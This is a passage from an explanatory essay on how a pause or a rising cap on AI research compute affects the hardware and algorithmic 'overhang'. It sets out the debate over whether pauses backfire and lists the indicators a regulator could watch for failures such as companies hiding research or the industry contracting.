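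The jump grows quickly with the length of the pause, but its size depends heavily on the assumed rates. A reader commenting on the essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated that after a three-year pause, a training run could use about 32,000 times as much effective compute. That figure multiplies a 64-fold gain from hardware, a 64-fold gain from algorithms and an eightfold increase in budgets. For hardware, the reader took a fourfold improvement between two generations of a graphics card and assumed three more such steps in three years. At the rates used here, hardware would add 2.2-fold and algorithms 27-fold, so the total with the same eightfold budget increase would be about 470-fold.

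### Whether pauses backfire

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that such jumps are one of several ways a pause could do more harm than good. She notes that the price-performance of graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, chips would offer 16 times the performance per dollar after ten years, even if nobody improved the algorithms. If the pause then ended all at once, AI would improve suddenly, and researchers would have less time to find and correct dangerous behaviour. She also thinks safety research would suffer during the pause, because researchers could test their ideas only on older models.

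Her other objections concern enforcement. She expects a realistic pause to leave out some countries, which would try to attract researchers and investment. Companies in the restricted countries might secretly use foreign computers or exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. As other countries caught up, political pressure to end the pause quickly would grow, so a planned, gradual end would be unlikely. Belrose also opposes a worldwide pause because she fears the government needed to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny.

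*Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that a pause would also slow the work that creates the overhang. Without large training runs to supply, chipmakers would invest less, companies would spend less on research and infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. Some steps also have to happen in order, so developers couldn't make up several years of work in a few months. The essay concludes that developers would only partly catch up, and that a pause would usually still gain time.

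How much this reply helps depends on what the pause covers. One reader of the essay estimated that a pause on only the largest runs would leave about 90% of the overhang, because research on existing models would continue. Another pointed out that people also buy advanced chips for games and for running existing models, and that chipmakers' existing commitments would delay any cut in chip research by a few years. Both objections are convincing for a six-month pause, but much less so for a long limit on research compute.

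Historical comparisons don't settle the dispute. AI Impacts studied overhang in other technologies, but a comment on the study suggests that most of them depended on research into the technology itself, which would stop during a pause. Progress in AI may instead depend on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. The website If Anyone Builds It criticises Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for citing overhang in 2023 as a reason to move fast and then building far more hardware, which would make an overhang larger. His conduct may be evidence about his motives, but it doesn't show that the overhang argument is wrong.

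### How a longer restriction reduces the overhang

felipecalerof expects that over a restriction of about five years, weaker demand would slow the improvement of chips and therefore the growth of the overhang, which he calls "overhang decay". A cap on research compute would also slow the improvement of algorithms, which a pause on training runs hardly affects.

At the rates above, a five-year pause that covered only large training runs would leave an overhang of about 900-fold in effective compute per dollar. If the growth rates of both algorithms and hardware halved, the overhang would be much smaller but still large, at about 30-fold. Both figures exclude any chips or money that companies saved up.

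Reducing one kind of overhang, or unused potential, can increase another. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* separates overhang in investment, hardware and software. In the model, pausing improvements in software efficiency while hardware keeps improving can make a later acceleration faster, because developers can begin it with more AI systems doing research at once. The example rule could have a similar effect if companies kept buying chips to serve customers and switched those chips to research as soon as the rule ended.

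With staff growth unchanged, the field would be about eight months behind on that day. If research compute immediately returned to the level it would have reached without the rule, the delay would shrink to about two months within a year. If it returned only to its old growth rate, the delay would grow to a year. How much of the lost compute companies can regain when a rule ends therefore matters almost as much as the rule itself.

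### A sudden stop or a rising cap

A cap that rises on a schedule slows progress through every level of capability, while a short pause only delays it. felipecalerof prefers the rising cap because he thinks extra time is most valuable during "critical windows", when models are close enough to being dangerous that researchers can study the danger, but are not yet dangerous.

Suppose such a window covers a tenfold range of effective compute. Without a rule, effective compute in the example grows ninefold a year, so developers pass through the window in just over a year. A six-month pause before the window starts doesn't lengthen that time, and may shorten it if developers are still catching up. Under the example rule, developers would take about 1.8 years to pass through if staff growth stayed the same, and 2.1 years if it slowed too.

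A schedule also lets companies order fewer chips, finish the experiments they have started and arrange their debts for slower growth, which reduces the risk of defaults. But advance notice gives them time to stockpile chips.

A regulator could avoid a sudden jump at the end by letting the cap rise faster instead of removing it. If the example rule's cap rose fivefold a year after the first three years, it would take a little over three more years to reach the level companies would have reached without any rule. The drawback is that the restriction would last about twice as long.

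Because officials might be slow to adjust a cap, felipecalerof suggests automatic limits that take effect at set thresholds, or a schedule that applies unless officials override it. He accepts that a complete pause could be better in some cases, such as when a danger might appear without warning.

### Temporary and lasting rules

If companies expect a rule to end on a fixed date, they have a reason to keep their teams and chip orders. That reduces the risk of lasting damage but preserves more of the overhang. If they expect the rule to last, they have less reason to keep either. Investors would lower their valuations further, and some researchers would choose other careers. A lasting rule is therefore more likely to slow the supply of chips and talent, but also more likely to cause the contraction a regulator may want to avoid.

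Temporary rules can also last much longer than planned. According to Astral Codex Ten, Matthew Barnett cited a supposedly temporary ban on above-ground nuclear tests that became permanent. But a lasting limit gets harder to enforce as better methods and chips allow more people to exceed it. felipecalerof adds that a larger overhang gives companies and countries more to gain by breaking the rules.

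The feedback loop could also change in strength while a long-lasting rule is in force. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces explosive growth within six years. Extending an estimate for a three-year rule to ten years therefore requires checking how much research AI systems have taken over.

### What to watch after the rule takes effect

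Changes in research inputs would appear well before changes in algorithmic efficiency. If staff growth continued under the example rule, efficiency would rise about 2.6-fold in the first year, 2.3-fold in the second and 2.2-fold in the third, compared with threefold a year without the rule. Current efficiency estimates are too uncertain to show the first-year difference, so an assessor who relied on them might not notice a failure until the rule had almost ended.

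Research compute should grow about 1.7-fold a year. The assessor should count operations as well as dollars, because prices change. If spending on compute rises 30% a year while the price of an operation falls 25%, compute grows 1.7-fold, so a modest budget increase could use the whole allowance. Cunningham and colleagues note that no standard price index covers AI research, because compute gets cheaper while wages don't. They also found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI research assistants, so the regulator would have to require companies to report it.

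Staff figures should separate researchers from engineers and other employees, and show seniority, because total headcount could keep rising while a company lost its most experienced researchers. For investment, the assessor should follow new funding, the interest rates AI companies pay, missed repayments and cancelled data centres. Spending announcements are less informative because companies may not spend the money.

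Efficiency should be measured at several sizes of training run, by checking each year how much compute the best known methods need to reach the same test scores. If gains continue on small runs but stop on large ones, researchers are probably still finding new methods but can't confirm that they work at scale. If gains slow at every size, researchers are probably finding fewer methods. A sudden increase in gains may not last if it comes from one part of training. For example, code that already runs chips at half their maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

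Chip sales, data-centre construction, hiring and model releases in other countries would show whether the work was moving there. These were already growing before the rule, so an assessor would have to compare them with their earlier trends.

If companies use less compute than the rule allows, the limit may be too loose or the industry may be contracting. Staff and investment figures would show which is happening, because both would keep growing under a loose limit and fall in a contraction.

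| Failure | Research compute | Staff and investment | Efficiency | Activity abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is too loose | Below the limit but growing as companies had planned | Grow as before | Rises at its old rate | Follows its earlier trend |
| Companies hide research | Declared use is within the limit, but they own far more chips than their customers could be using | Grow as before | Rises at its old rate | Follows its earlier trend |
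| Researchers find substitutes | At the limit | Staff, or spending on data, grows faster | Slows briefly and then recovers, perhaps on small runs first | Follows its earlier trend |
| Research moves abroad | At or below the limit | Fall at home | Barely slows worldwide | Chip purchases, hiring and releases rise above trend |
| The industry contracts | Far below the limit, perhaps falling | Both fall, with defaults and cancelled sites | Slows sharply after a delay | Falls if the rule is worldwide, and may rise if it isn't |
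| A large overhang builds up | At the limit, while companies collect chips they could switch to research | Companies hold large cash reserves | Rises on small runs, with many methods untested on large ones | Chip production keeps growing quickly |
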